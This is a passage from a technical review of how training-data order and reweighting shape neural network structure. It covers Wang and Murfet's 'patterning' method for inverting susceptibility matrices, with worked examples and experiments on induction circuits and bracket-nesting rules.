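*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) provides evidence against a general critical period. Unlike people, language models learned a second language at least as well after the first as when they learned both together. They also tended to forget the first language.

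Other studies found lasting benefits from early data. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), training on abstract data improved later question answering most when the abstract data came before ordinary text, less when it came partway through, and not at all on average when it came afterwards.

Some benefits of changing the data early appear only after later fine-tuning. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept the total amount of music-related text fixed but moved some of it from a final training stage into pretraining. This made the model worse at predicting such text right after the final stage, but better at it after further fine-tuning on chemistry. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) similarly found that safety training held up better under later fine-tuning on mathematics if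 it began at the start of pretraining or 20% of the way through. An early change can therefore make behaviour more durable, though neither result shows which internal structure is responsible.

In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the longest test that also examined a circuit. They trained two models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on the same 100 billion tokens. For one model, they moved examples that were useful for forming a matching-and-copying circuit into the first 1.2 billion tokens. In shorter runs, returning to ordinary data after 1.2 billion tokens had worked better than after 0.3, 0.6 or 2 billion.

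At the end of training, the model with the special opening had a perplexity of 12.503, compared with 12.558 for the other model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The gap is only about 0.4%, and each condition had a single run. However, the gap was about the same size at 75 billion tokens, and in three pairs of 3-billion-token runs with different initial weights, perplexity had always been lower with the special opening, by 1.0% to 1.6%.

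The model with the special opening formed the circuit sooner and was better at matching early in training, but by the end it had lost this advantage on a fixed reference measure. Forming the circuit sooner may have helped the model learn other things from the later data. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that a similar opening helped the model learn facts later.

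## How does one compute the data change that produces a wanted structure?

A response matrix predicts how a network's observables would change after a small shift in the data. To find the data for a wanted structure, Wang and Murfet start from the wanted change in the observables and invert the matrix to get the data shift. They call this method, patterning, the dual of interpretability, which works out the structure of an existing network.

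### The patterning equation

Let μ be the list of posterior averages of the chosen observables, such as one number for each attention head, and let h list the weights of the different kinds of training data. For small changes,

dμ = χ dh

where dh is the change in the data weights, dμ is the resulting change in the averages, and χ is the response matrix, which researchers estimate from covariances. (This version absorbs the constant nβ into χ.) The change in each observable is a sum over the kinds of data, with each susceptibility multiplied by the change in that kind's weight.

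To use the relation in reverse, one writes the wanted change as a list of numbers, called the target, and solves for dh. There are usually far more kinds of data than observables, so many solutions exist. Wang and Murfet take the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. To find it, split any solution into a weighted sum of the rows of χ and a remainder at right angles to every row. The remainder changes no observable, so it only makes the reweighting larger. The smallest solution therefore has no remainder, which means that dh = χᵀc for some list of numbers c. Substituting this into the forward relation gives χχᵀc = dμ, and so

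dh = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹ dμ

This formula requires that no row of χ is a combination of the others. The general version is

dh = χ† dμ

where χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse. If no reweighting reaches the target exactly, this version gives the smallest of those that come closest.

A small reweighting is sensible because the forward relation is accurate only for small changes. But how to measure its size is a matter of convention. Minimising the sum of squares tends to spread the change over many examples, whereas minimising the sum of absolute changes would tend to concentrate it on a few.

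### An example with three kinds of data

Suppose that the training data contain equal amounts of code, news and fiction, and that the observables measure the complexity of two attention heads, P and Q. The susceptibilities, which are invented, are:

| | Code | News | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head P | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Head Q | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Each row sums to zero because susceptibilities average to zero over the training data. All three kinds of data start with a weight of 1.

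The target (1, 0) means raising P by 1 without changing Q. The matrix χχᵀ has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the formula divides P's row by 6 and gives dh = (1/3, −1/6, −1/6). Code now has a weight of about 1.33, while news and fiction each have about 0.83. P changes by 2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1, and the effects of news and fiction on Q cancel. For the target (0, 1), the formula gives dh = (0, 1/2, −1/2), which moves weight from fiction to news.

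The singular value decomposition shows what the inverse does in general. It writes any matrix as a sum of modes:

χ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode pairs a data pattern v with a structure u, which is a pattern of changes in the observables. Changing the data by v changes the observables by σu, where σ is the coupling strength. In the example, the pattern "more code, less of everything else" is paired with head P, with σ = √6 (about 2.45), and "more news, less fiction" is paired with head Q, with σ = √2 (about 1.41). In a real network, a structure usually involves many heads. An example is the component that separates the induction circuit from the rest of the model.

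In these terms, the patterning equation becomes

dh = Σ (u·dμ / σ) v

with the sum over all modes whose strength isn't zero. It measures how much of each structure the target contains, divides by the coupling strength, and adds up the corresponding data patterns. When the target is a single structure, the answer is simply its data pattern, scaled by 1/σ.

### Weak coupling and extreme weights

If head Q were ten times less sensitive, its row would be (0, 0.1, −0.1). Raising Q by 1 would then require dh = (0, 5, −5), which would give fiction a weight of −4. A negative weight rewards the network for predicting fiction badly. The usual language-model loss has no upper limit, so nothing in the fiction term would limit how bad those predictions become.

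The patterning equation puts no limits on the weights. Suppose, though, that no weight can go below zero, the total weight must stay fixed, and P must not change. Then the most one can do is remove all the fiction and double the news. According to the forward relation, this raises Q by 0.2, a fifth of the target.

Weak coupling can also arise when both heads respond strongly but in nearly the same way. If Q's row were (2, −0.9, −1.1), raising Q while holding P fixed would again require the data change (0, 5, −5), because only the small difference between the rows can separate the heads.

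Real networks behave similarly. In the small language model that Wang and Murfet studied, the first component explains about 43 times as much of the variation in the heads' responses as the second, which is linked to the induction circuit. Coupling strength is proportional to the square root of the variation explained, so a given change along the second component requires about 6.5 times as much reweighting as the same change along the first.

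### Targets that no reweighting can reach

Suppose the network has a third head, R, whose response to each kind of data is the sum of P's and Q's. With the original numbers, R's row is (2, 0, −2). Any reweighting of code, news and fiction then changes R by the sum of its changes to P and Q, so no reweighting can produce the target (1, 0, 0), which raises P alone.

The pseudo-inverse still returns an answer, dh = (2/9, −5/18, 1/18), which raises P by 2/3, lowers Q by 1/3 and raises R by 1/3. This result has the smallest possible squared error, but it changes two heads that were supposed to stay the same. One should therefore multiply the answer by χ and compare the result with the target before training on the data change. For the target (1, 1, −1), the pseudo-inverse returns no change, because this target is orthogonal to every structural change the data can produce.

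The limit depends on the available data as well as the network. If the training set also contained poetry, and poetry's effect on R differed from the sum of its effects on P and Q, the target (1, 0, 0) would become reachable. But reweighting can't add a kind of text that the training set lacks, so someone would have to find or write it.

The opposite problem is that many reweightings may reach the same target. Suppose the code is half Python and half Java, and both heads respond identically to the two languages. Moving weight from Python to Java then changes neither P nor Q to first order, though it could change a head that nobody measured. With thousands of examples and only a few observables, thousands of independent reweightings leave the observables unchanged to first order. The smallest reweighting that reaches the target avoids needless changes to the data, but it may not cause the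 fewest side effects, since a small change could have a large effect on an unmeasured part of the network.

### Inverting an estimate

Researchers have to invert an estimate of χ, and Elliott and Murfet point out that a good estimate of a matrix can still give a poor estimate of its pseudo-inverse. An error of size δ in the estimate causes an error of order δ/σ² in the pseudo-inverse for a mode of strength σ, so weak modes magnify errors the most.

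For example, suppose head Q's true row is (0, 0.1, −0.1), but sampling errors of 0.05 make the estimate (0, 0.05, −0.05). For the target (0, 1), the equation then gives (0, 10, −10), which would raise Q by 2 instead of 1. Errors of the same size in the original row, (0, 1, −1), would make the result only about 5% too large.

The problem is worse when the true strength is zero. If Q doesn't respond to the data, the correct pseudo-inverse gives no reweighting for it. But if noise makes the estimated row (0, 0.01, −0.01), the pseudo-inverse gives (0, 50, −50). Reducing the noise tenfold makes this reweighting ten times larger, so a more accurate estimate of χ gives a less accurate estimate of its pseudo-inverse.

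Elliott and Murfet's remedy is ridge regularisation, which replaces the pseudo-inverse with

χᵀ(χχᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where λ is a positive number that the researcher chooses and I is the identity matrix. This is the dh that minimises ‖χ dh − dμ‖² + λ‖dh‖², so it gives up some accuracy in reaching the target for a smaller reweighting. Each factor 1/σ becomes σ/(σ² + λ), which can never exceed 1/(2√λ).

With Q's weak row and λ = 0.02, the prescription for raising Q by 1 falls from (0, 5, −5) to (0, 2.5, −2.5), which raises Q by only 0.5. Head P still reaches 99.7% of its target with the same λ. The result is also much less sensitive to errors in the row. With the faulty row (0, 0.05, −0.05), the prescription is (0, 2, −2), which raises Q by 0.4 rather than 0.5. The row that was entirely noise now leads to a change of about 0.5 in each weight, rather than 50.

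Elliott and Murfet show that, for any fixed λ, the ridge inverse of the estimated matrix converges to the ridge inverse of the true one as the amount of data grows. This limit differs from the true pseudo-inverse by at most order λ/σ³, where σ is the weakest nonzero strength. A larger λ therefore makes the answer more stable but moves this limit further from the true pseudo-inverse. Ridge regularisation can also give negative weights. In the example with the correct row, fiction still has a weight of −1.5.

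It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a large reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. They used the ordinary pseudo-inverse and didn't test whether regularisation would change their results. With few observables and many examples, the rows of χ are probably independent, but they can still be nearly alike, as with the two heads that respond in almost the same way.

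### How far the linear prediction holds

The relation dμ = χ dh holds only in the linear regime because χ is a slope measured at the original data distribution and may differ at the new one.

In practice, researchers often use the equation only for its direction. Wang and colleagues give training example j the weight

ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ† dμ)ⱼ

and choose α, the strength of the intervention, by trial. Doubling α has the same effect on the weights as doubling the target, so the theory doesn't determine the strength separately. If α is small, training may produce a change too small to detect among the differences between seeds. If it is large, the linear prediction may fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own interventions were outside the range where the theory guarantees a result, and Wang and Murfet suggest that this may explain an unexpected result in one of their experiments.

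The approximation is especially fragile near a transition between two solutions. Take a posterior split between phases U and V, as in Lee and colleagues' account of influence, and an observable that averages 0 in U and 1 in V. Its overall average is then V's share of the posterior. Suppose that adding x to the weight of some data multiplies the odds of V against U by eˣ. The slope of the average is V's share times U's share:

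| V's share at the start | Slope | Wanted share | x from the linear formula | x actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 50% | 49.5 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | 2.0 | 4.6 |

The formula gives a change more than ten times as large as necessary before the transition and less than half as large as necessary halfway through it. The direction is right in both cases, which is some justification for using the formula to choose the direction and finding the strength by experiment.

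The simulated magnet that Elliott and Murfet use as an illustration is a more extreme case. Near the critical temperature, its response to a magnetic field grows without limit as the magnet gets larger, so the range of fields for which a linear prediction works shrinks towards zero.

Their simulation also shows how a measurement can miss a transition. At low temperatures, the simulation stayed in one of two states, with most spins up or most spins down, and the measured covariances collapsed, even though the full distribution includes both states and has large covariances. Elliott and Murfet compare this to sampling around a single trained network, which likewise misses a possible switch from U to V if the sampler never leaves U. This seriously limits anyone who wants to replace one mechanism with another, unless they also measure a network that already uses the second mechanism.

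### One-off and online patterning

Wang and Murfet distinguish one-off patterning, which changes the data once before training, from online patterning, which adjusts it during training. In the one-off version, researchers train a network normally, estimate χ, compute the data weights, and train a new network with those data weights throughout. In the online version, they would estimate χ at a checkpoint, adjust the data weights slightly, continue training, and repeat.

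Online patterning would make several small adjustments, each based on a new measurement, which should stay closer to the linear regime than one large change. It could also change an example's weight during training if the example helps at one stage and hinders at another, which fixed weights can't do. However, it would have to rely on measurements made before the wanted structure exists, and these may provide little information about it.

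Online patterning also requires repeated measurements. Wang and Murfet put the compute for training their language model, which has 3 million weights, at about 15 million forward passes, each of which runs the network on one sample. Measuring susceptibilities at a single checkpoint for a visualisation took about 40 million, so ten such measurements would take about 27 times as much compute as training. Their one-off experiment on the induction circuit needed susceptibilities for far more tokens and took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times as much compute as training. They hope online patterning would take less compute overall, because it might need only subtle changes to the data during a few critical periods, after which the original data could finish developing the structure.

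Neither Wang and Murfet nor Wang and colleagues tested the online version, and there appears to be no published trial of it as of December 2026. The closest work is *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026). They trained a transformer with 15 million weights on 16 × 16 grids in which a connected path of occupied cells always ran from bottom to top. To make each grid, they filled each cell with some probability, called the density, and discarded the grid if it had no such path. The density varied between grids.

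Hitchcock and colleagues estimated susceptibilities at checkpoints throughout training, focusing on cells that had to be occupied for the path to exist. The results suggested that the network would learn about paths more easily from sparse grids. They then trained new networks on mixtures that favoured either sparse or dense grids, and the networks whose mixtures favoured sparse grids did learn to produce connected paths sooner.

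This is a successful test of a prediction from susceptibilities, but it isn't online patterning. The researchers chose the direction of the change by interpreting the measurements rather than by inverting a response matrix, and they kept each mixture fixed during training. The measurements favoured sparse grids at every checkpoint, so there was no reason in them to change the mixture partway through.

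## Can computed reweighting strengthen or suppress a known circuit?

Wang and Murfet tried one-off patterning on the induction circuit in the two-layer, attention-only transformer that Baker and colleagues had already measured. The circuit was a convenient target because researchers knew which heads belonged to it and could score those heads without using susceptibilities. They predicted that the circuit would form later or not at all if the data paired with it got less weight, and sooner if that data got more.

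### From a component to token weights

The network has 3 million weights, 16 heads and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. Wang and Murfet estimated how each head in the trained network responds to each token of training text. They then combined a token's 16 susceptibilities into one score, its position along the second principal component:

s = u₁χ₁ + u₂χ₂ + … + u₁₆χ₁₆

Here χⱼ is head j's response to the token, and uⱼ is that head's loading on the component. Tokens that complete an induction pattern tend to have strongly negative scores. In an abstract about an enzyme, for example, the most negative scores fell on rare biological terms, and only from their second appearance onward.

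When the target is a single structure, the patterning equation recommends a change proportional to these scores. Wang and Murfet used a simplified version. They chose a number a and gave each token this weight in the loss:

- a, if s is below −2
- 1, if s is above 0
- 1 + (a − 1)(−s/2), if s is in between

The researchers trained networks with a = 0, 1, 2 and 4, which gave a token with a score of −1 a weight of 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2.5. Whenever the equation raised the weight of tokens with negative scores, it would also have lowered the weight of tokens with positive scores, many of them word endings. The researchers used the measured scores to determine which tokens to reweight and chose a to set how much.

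To save compute, the researchers measured only enough text for about 4,000 training steps. They then trained four new networks per condition from scratch for up to about 20,000 steps, repeating the text several times. The networks with a = 1 also trained on repeated text, so they are a fairer baseline than the original network, which trained for 50,000 steps on more varied data.

The component measures a balance between the induction circuit and the other heads, so its value could change while the induction heads stay the same. The prefix-matching scores are a more direct test of whether the intervention worked.

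### Effects on the heads

| Weight a | Induction heads | Variation explained by the second component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none form | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Form earlier, with higher scores | 2.88% |
| 4 | Form earlier, with higher scores; often three | 2.16% |

The prefix-matching scores changed in the predicted direction, and they are independent of the measurements that Wang and Murfet used to choose the weights. This is good evidence that the reweighting affected the circuit. It is less clear whether a weight of 0 prevents the circuit or only delays it. Induction heads formed at about step 7,000 in the similar network that Lee and colleagues trained, so a delayed circuit would have to form nearly three times as late to be missed in a 20,000-step run.

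The percentages in the table come from one network per condition. The second component explains about a third as much variation when a = 0 as when a = 1, which is consistent with the circuit being absent when a = 0. But it explains no more when a = 2 or 4 than when a = 1, although the heads are stronger. The percentage can apparently show that the circuit is absent, but it is a poor measure of the circuit's strength.

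Reweighting also reduced the heads' average susceptibility to induction patterns more than it increased it. Susceptibility was about a tenth of the baseline with a weight of 0, while with weights of 2 and 4 it rose sooner but was only slightly larger than the baseline. The theory describes much smaller changes in weight, and the experiment tested only the direction of the effect, not a predicted size.

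Scores for previous-token heads followed much the same pattern as those for induction heads. This is a little surprising, because Şahin and colleagues suggested that previous-token heads form even without an incentive to copy, since they also help join the pieces of words. Their network was over 300 times larger, so the two results may not conflict.

### Side effects

Wang and Murfet checked for unintended changes by averaging the susceptibilities over several other kinds of token. With a weight of 0, the responses to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets all changed somewhat. The change for word endings makes sense because the second component contrasts them with induction patterns. With weights of 2 and 4, the responses ended up close to the baseline.

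The reweighting also made the networks worse at predicting ordinary text. In a comparison of one network per condition, the baseline had the lowest test loss, and the network with a weight of 0 had the highest. Most of the loss curves separated at about the time the induction circuit normally forms. The curve for a weight of 4 separated sooner, perhaps because the circuit formed earlier or because the reweighting was more extreme.

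A stronger induction circuit therefore didn't make the network a better language model. This makes sense because the test loss weights every token equally, and training with unequal weights minimises a different loss.

Suppression can raise validation loss considerably in larger networks too. Şahin and colleagues trained a one-billion-weight model without computing the loss on copyable tokens. After 5,000 steps, its validation loss was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for ordinary training. Ignoring the same number of random tokens gave 2.70, so nearly all of the increase came from which tokens they excluded rather than how many.

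Adding whole documents to strengthen the circuit may do less harm to the model's other abilities than reweighting tokens does. When Chen, Luo and Pan added training samples chosen to promote induction heads, they found no detectable harm to general language modelling or factual recall in three Pythia models.

### Dissolving one "fin" and growing another

Wang and Murfet also changed the data by hand to test whether this would affect other structures. They used a two-dimensional map of tokens from *Embryology of a Language Model*, made with UMAP, which places items with similar measurements close together. Each point is a token in context, positioned according to the 16 heads' responses to it. One protruding part of the map, the "spacing fin", consists of spaces, newlines and similar tokens. Their position along the fin depends on how many spacing tokens come directly before them.

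To remove the fin, Wang and Murfet replaced each run of spaces in the training text with a single space, and each run of spaces ending in newlines with a single newline. In the retrained network's map, the tokens that had formed the fin moved towards the tail and spread out. The new network predicted the original text slightly worse than the original network did, but it did almost as well on text without the long runs, so most of the damage was probably confined to the spacing tokens.

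Creating a structure is a harder test than removing one. Wang and Murfet replaced half the closing braces in the training text with runs of 1 to 50 braces. A new fin appeared in the map, ordered by the number of preceding delimiters. The retrained network's loss on the original text was almost the same as the original network's.

The new fin may not come entirely from retraining, because the two maps used different text. The map with the new fin shows the retrained network's responses to the altered text, while the other shows the original network's responses to the original text, which presumably contains few long runs of braces. The original network might also produce something like a fin on the altered text. Mapping its responses to that text would show how much of the fin came from retraining.

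In both experiments, Wang and Murfet worked out the changes by looking at the map rather than by using the patterning equation. The results support the more basic claim that patterns in the data affect how a network's responses are organised. They don't show which heads count spaces or braces, and both changes also had some effect on the responses to numbers.

### The cost of scoring every token

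Scoring tokens took nearly all of the experiment's compute, which was about 500 times that of the original training run. The sampler used four chains of 300 draws for each of the 16 heads, so scoring the tokens in one stretch of text took 16 × 4 × 300 = 19,200 forward passes. Scoring about 400,000 stretches took about 7.7 billion.

Training for 50,000 steps takes about 15 million passes, so a 20,000-step run takes about 6 million. The compute spent on scoring would cover nearly 1,300 such runs, enough to try many hand-written rules and keep the best one.

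Wang and Murfet expect measurement to take less compute relative to training as models grow. If developers use compute efficiently, training compute grows with the square of model size, while the compute needed to measure one checkpoint grows only in proportion to size. But this assumes that the number of heads and the amount of text measured stay fixed. Larger models also train on more text, so if every token needs a score, scoring compute also grows with the square of model size.

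They suggest training a second model to predict the scores, and report that leaving out many of the heads gives similar results. Wang and colleagues later applied patterning to a reward model, in September 2026 work they describe as the first use of the method beyond small models and synthetic tasks.

### Would a simpler rule have worked as well?

One would expect a circuit that predicts repeats to weaken when repeats no longer count towards the loss. The work of Aoyama and colleagues makes this expectation more precise. Let r be the reliability of repeats, the chance that copying gives the right token. If completed repeats have weight a in the loss and everything else has weight 1, the effective reliability becomes

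a r / (a r + 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, weights of 0, 2 and 4 give effective reliabilities of 0, 0.67 and 0.8. According to Aoyama and colleagues' fitted boundary, induction heads never form when reliability is below about 0.16, however frequent the repeats are. This calculation is rough because it treats every completed repeat alike and uses a boundary fitted to other networks. Combined with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that more repetition strengthens the heads, it still predicts the direction of Wang and Murfet's main results without using susceptibilities.

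Simple rules about repeated pairs have also worked, both for suppressing copying (Şahin and colleagues) and for speeding up the formation of induction heads (Lee and colleagues). Wang and Murfet didn't compare their scores with such a rule, so it's unclear whether the scores work better. They also didn't compare them with reweighting the same number of random tokens, but this matters less because random tokens would probably have done little, judging by the controls in Şahin and colleagues' experiment and in Chen, Luo and Pan's.

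The definition of an induction pattern that Baker and colleagues used already provided a suitable rule, since finding repeated but uncommon pairs requires little more than counting. Without training anything, one could check how many of the tokens that score below −2 fit this definition. If nearly all of them do, counting could identify repeated pairs with less compute than scoring. If many don't, the most informative experiment would reweight only the tokens on which the score and the definition disagree.

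Some evidence suggests that choosing samples by measurement can work better than choosing them by a rule. Chen, Luo and Pan compared their most influential samples with a control group that contained the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens and was matched for subject area and entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The influential samples strengthened the induction head more than the controls did. The influence estimates therefore detected something that counting repeated sequences would miss, though this doesn't establish that susceptibilities would do the same.

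The same researchers also found a way to use such measurements with less computation. They had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential samples for the smallest Pythia model, then write programs to generate new text with those patterns. Adding this text raised induction scores by about 10% to 16% in four models with 14 million to 160 million weights. In the largest of the four, this text worked better than text based on that model's own influential samples. Measuring a small network once may therefore be enough to find patterns that also work in larger ones.

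Measurement should be most useful when nobody can guess which training data affects a circuit. The induction experiment doesn't test this case, because Wang and Murfet recognised the second component from heads and text patterns that researchers already understood. The spacing fin comes closer, since researchers discovered it only by measuring susceptibilities. But once Wang and Murfet saw what the fin consisted of, they could disrupt it with a simple edit to the text.

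## Can reweighting choose between two algorithms that fit the training data equally well?

Reweighting the induction data changed how strongly a single circuit formed. Wang and Murfet also tried to change which of two rules a network learns, using a task in which both rules fit every training example. The task, in which small transformers learn to accept or reject strings of brackets, comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues.

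### A counting rule and a nesting rule

Each string has an even number of brackets, up to 40. One can draw it as a path that goes up a step for every opening bracket and down a step for every closing bracket:

```
    (()())          ())(()          (())))

     /\/\                            /\
    /    \          /\  /\          /  \
    ------          ------          ------
                      \/                \

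\
```

The string on the left nests properly, so its path ends at zero and never goes below it. The middle string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but its path dips below zero because a closing bracket comes before its matching opening bracket. The string on the right has two more closing brackets than opening ones, so its path ends below zero.

The counting rule accepts every string whose path ends at zero. The nesting rule also requires the path never to go below zero. The rules disagree only on strings whose path goes below zero but ends at zero, and Li and colleagues withheld all such strings from training. The training set contained 100,000 properly nested strings, labelled "accept", and 100,000 strings with unequal counts, labelled "reject". Each network made five passes through the set.

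Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 of the withheld strings. They defined out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy as the proportion that a network rejects, so a perfect nesting network scores 1 and a perfect counting network scores 0.

The experiment used 270 transformers, with one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, three levels of weight decay, five sets of initial weights and three data orders. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the two kinds used in training. On the withheld strings, 66 networks scored 0 and 28 scored at least 0.9, but only three rejected every string.

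The number of layers had a large effect. Of the 66 networks that scored 0, 61 had one layer and five had three. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, and two-layer networks tended towards it more than three-layer networks did. Weight decay pushed networks with one or three layers towards counting, but pushed those with two layers towards nesting. The number of heads made no significant difference. Even with the same settings, changing only the initial weights or only the data order could change OOD accuracy by more than 0.9.

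Some networks followed neither rule on the withheld strings. Eighteen one-layer networks, all trained without weight decay, accepted a withheld string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. This shortcut would fail on half the "reject" strings in training, so these networks must have used another method on those strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that weight decay normally removes it.

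Li and colleagues also searched the networks for attention heads that distinguish the positions where the path dips below zero from the other positions. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the withheld strings. The researchers then made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. OOD accuracy fell in networks whose heads consistently attended to the dips, but it rose in networks with a head that attends to the dips only when the string ends below zero. Getting a network to follow the nesting rule therefore doesn't fully determine how the network does it.

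### How complexity could decide between the rules

When two solutions have the same loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower complexity λ, the local learning coefficient. To define λ exactly, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss. Then

λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], in the limit as ε goes to zero

For example, in a model with two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight has no effect, and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε. Halving ε divides the strip's area by only √2, so λ = 1/2.

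For two solutions A and B, the logarithm of the posterior odds is, up to smaller terms,

log (P_A / P_B) = n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

Suppose there are n = 200,000 examples, the average losses L_A and L_B are equal, and B's complexity is higher by 2. Since log n is about 12.2, A leads by about 24 nats (units of natural logarithm), or odds of about 40 billion to one in A's favor.

However, this lead disappears if A's average loss is higher by 24.4/200,000, or about 0.00012. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 99.99% has a loss of 0.00010, while one that gives it 99.98% has a loss of 0.00020, so even that difference is almost enough. Wang and Murfet treat both rules as having zero training loss, but the loss of a trained classifier never quite reaches zero. Checking that complexity decides the outcome would require comparing the losses to at least four decimal places.

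The usual way to favour nesting would be to add some of the withheld strings to the training data, labelled "reject". If a counting network gives "reject" a probability of 1%, each of these strings adds 4.6 nats to its total loss, so six of them would outweigh a lead of 24 nats. This would steer training through the loss term, so it wouldn't test whether data can do so through complexity. Wang and Murfet therefore changed the training data using only strings on which the rules agree. If this works, it could help when a trainer has no examples that separate a wanted rule from an unwanted one.

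In some models, changing the data can't change λ. If the loss curves upwards in every direction around a solution, λ is half the number of weights, whatever the data. Neural networks usually also have flat directions, and Elliott and Murfet explain that susceptibilities of λ depend on details of the loss surface beyond its ordinary curvature. The exact λ is always rational, so it can't vary smoothly with the data, but the estimate that researchers use can, because it averages the loss over nearby weights at a fixed temperature.

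### The susceptibility gap

To favour nesting, Wang and Murfet wanted to lower the complexity of the nesting solution and raise that of the counting solution. The first row of the response matrix, χ_N, lists how extra weight on each training string would change the complexity of the nesting solution. The second row, χ_C, lists the same for the counting solution. The target changes in complexity are (−1, +1).

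Write a for the sum of the squares in χ_N, c for the sum of the squares in χ_C, and b for the sum of the products of matching entries. The patterning equation then gives

dh = [(a + b) χ_C − (b + c) χ_N] / (ac − b²)

If the two rows are equally large, then a = c. The numerator becomes (a + b)(χ_C − χ_N), the denominator becomes (a + b)(a − b), and the result is

dh = (χ_C − χ_N) / (a − b)

Each string's change in weight is therefore proportional to its susceptibility gap, χ_C − χ_N, so strings that make counting more complex relative to nesting get more weight. Wang and Murfet also assume that b = 0, but when a = c this affects only the size of the weights, not their pattern. The pattern does change when a ≠ c. For example, with b = 0 and c = 4a, the equation gives (χ_C/4 − χ_N)/a, so the simple gap would count χ_C four times too heavily.

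### From scores to new strings

Wang and Murfet used 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained, all with two or three layers, four heads per layer and the same weight decay. They scored 1,024 training strings on each network. To approximate χ_N, they averaged the scores from the three networks with the highest OOD accuracy, all about 0.91. For χ_C, they averaged the scores from the three with the lowest, at 0.111, 0.001 and 0.000. They needed the withheld strings to tell which networks followed which rule.

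Many of the strings that most raised the complexity of nesting relative to counting, such as (()))) in the drawing, would nest properly without two extra closing brackets at the end. Wang and Murfet call these strings "almost nested".

At the other extreme, the highest-ranked strings were properly nested ones with no pattern the researchers could recognise, so they instead used the most extreme "reject" strings, which ranked nearly as high. In these "almost equal" strings, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, the smallest nonzero difference possible in a string of even length. Their paths also tend to spend more steps below zero than above, as in ))(()).

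Wang and Murfet then wrote programs to generate more strings of each type and added them to the training data. Elliott and Murfet note that the gap only picked out extreme strings, and that the researchers described these strings in their own terms and used them to design new datasets. The experiment therefore tests a human interpretation of the scores as well as the scores.

The scores implied that almost nested strings would push networks towards counting. This might surprise someone choosing strings by hand, because near misses seem like good examples for teaching proper nesting. One possible explanation is that the paths of these strings go below zero only in the last two steps. A network that detects dips has little to work with, while a network that counts can reject the string from its final height. Almost equal strings often have long dips, which should make them easier for a nesting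 network.

### Retraining on the new data

Wang and Murfet trained 100 new networks on each dataset, combining ten sets of initial weights with ten data orders. They also estimated how the new datasets changed the complexity of 15 of the original networks.

| Training data | Complexity compared with the original data | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (baseline) | 0.310 |
| Extra almost nested strings | Rises substantially for nesting networks, hardly changes for counting networks | 0.004 |
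| Extra almost equal strings | Falls for all networks, most for nesting networks | 0.497 |

As predicted, the almost nested strings made the nesting solution more complex but had little effect on the counting solution, and all 100 retrained networks learned to count.

With the almost equal strings, the retrained networks moved in the intended direction. The strings were predicted to make counting more complex, but they made every network's solution less complex, and they helped nesting only because its complexity fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear prediction.

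The selection method may also have contributed, because the gap measures only a difference. A string that lowers the complexity of counting by 1 and of nesting by 3 has the same gap as one that raises counting's complexity by 1 and lowers nesting's by 1. The original scores could help distinguish these explanations. If almost equal strings had positive values of χ_C, the linear prediction failed for counting. If the values were negative, the researchers had chosen strings that were unlikely to make counting more complex.

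The changes were large. Among 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal. For the first new dataset, Wang and Murfet generated 18,300 almost nested strings and replaced 36,600 of the original "reject" strings with two copies of each. This made almost nested strings roughly 70 times as common.

The figures for the second dataset don't add up. Wang and Murfet report removing 67,100 "reject" strings and adding four copies of 19,000 almost equal ones, 76,000 in total. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the new dataset had 8,900 more "reject" strings than "accept" strings. Such an excess could make networks slightly more likely to reject, which would raise OOD accuracy. But the imbalance would be only about 52% to 48%, so it probably explains little of the rise from 0.310 to 0.497.

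A bigger concern is that both datasets replaced varied strings with repeated copies of one type, and the second replaced about two-thirds of the original "reject" strings. Qin and colleagues found that the variety of training sentences could affect which grammar rule a network learned. Wang and Murfet didn't train networks on a comparison dataset with the same number of replacements but randomly chosen strings, so some of the effect could come from reduced variety. Reduced variety alone wouldn't easily explain why the two datasets moved OOD accuracy in opposite directions, which is fairly good evidence that the type of string mattered.

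It is less certain that complexity caused the change. After the first replacement, almost nested strings made up about 18% of the data. If nesting networks had a loss 0.0007 higher than counting networks on these strings, this would cancel a 24-nat lead in the posterior. Such a difference is plausible, since even the best nesting networks that Wang and Murfet measured accepted about 9% of the withheld strings. Comparing the two groups' losses on almost nested strings would show whether the loss term could account for the result.

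### Why control worked better in one direction

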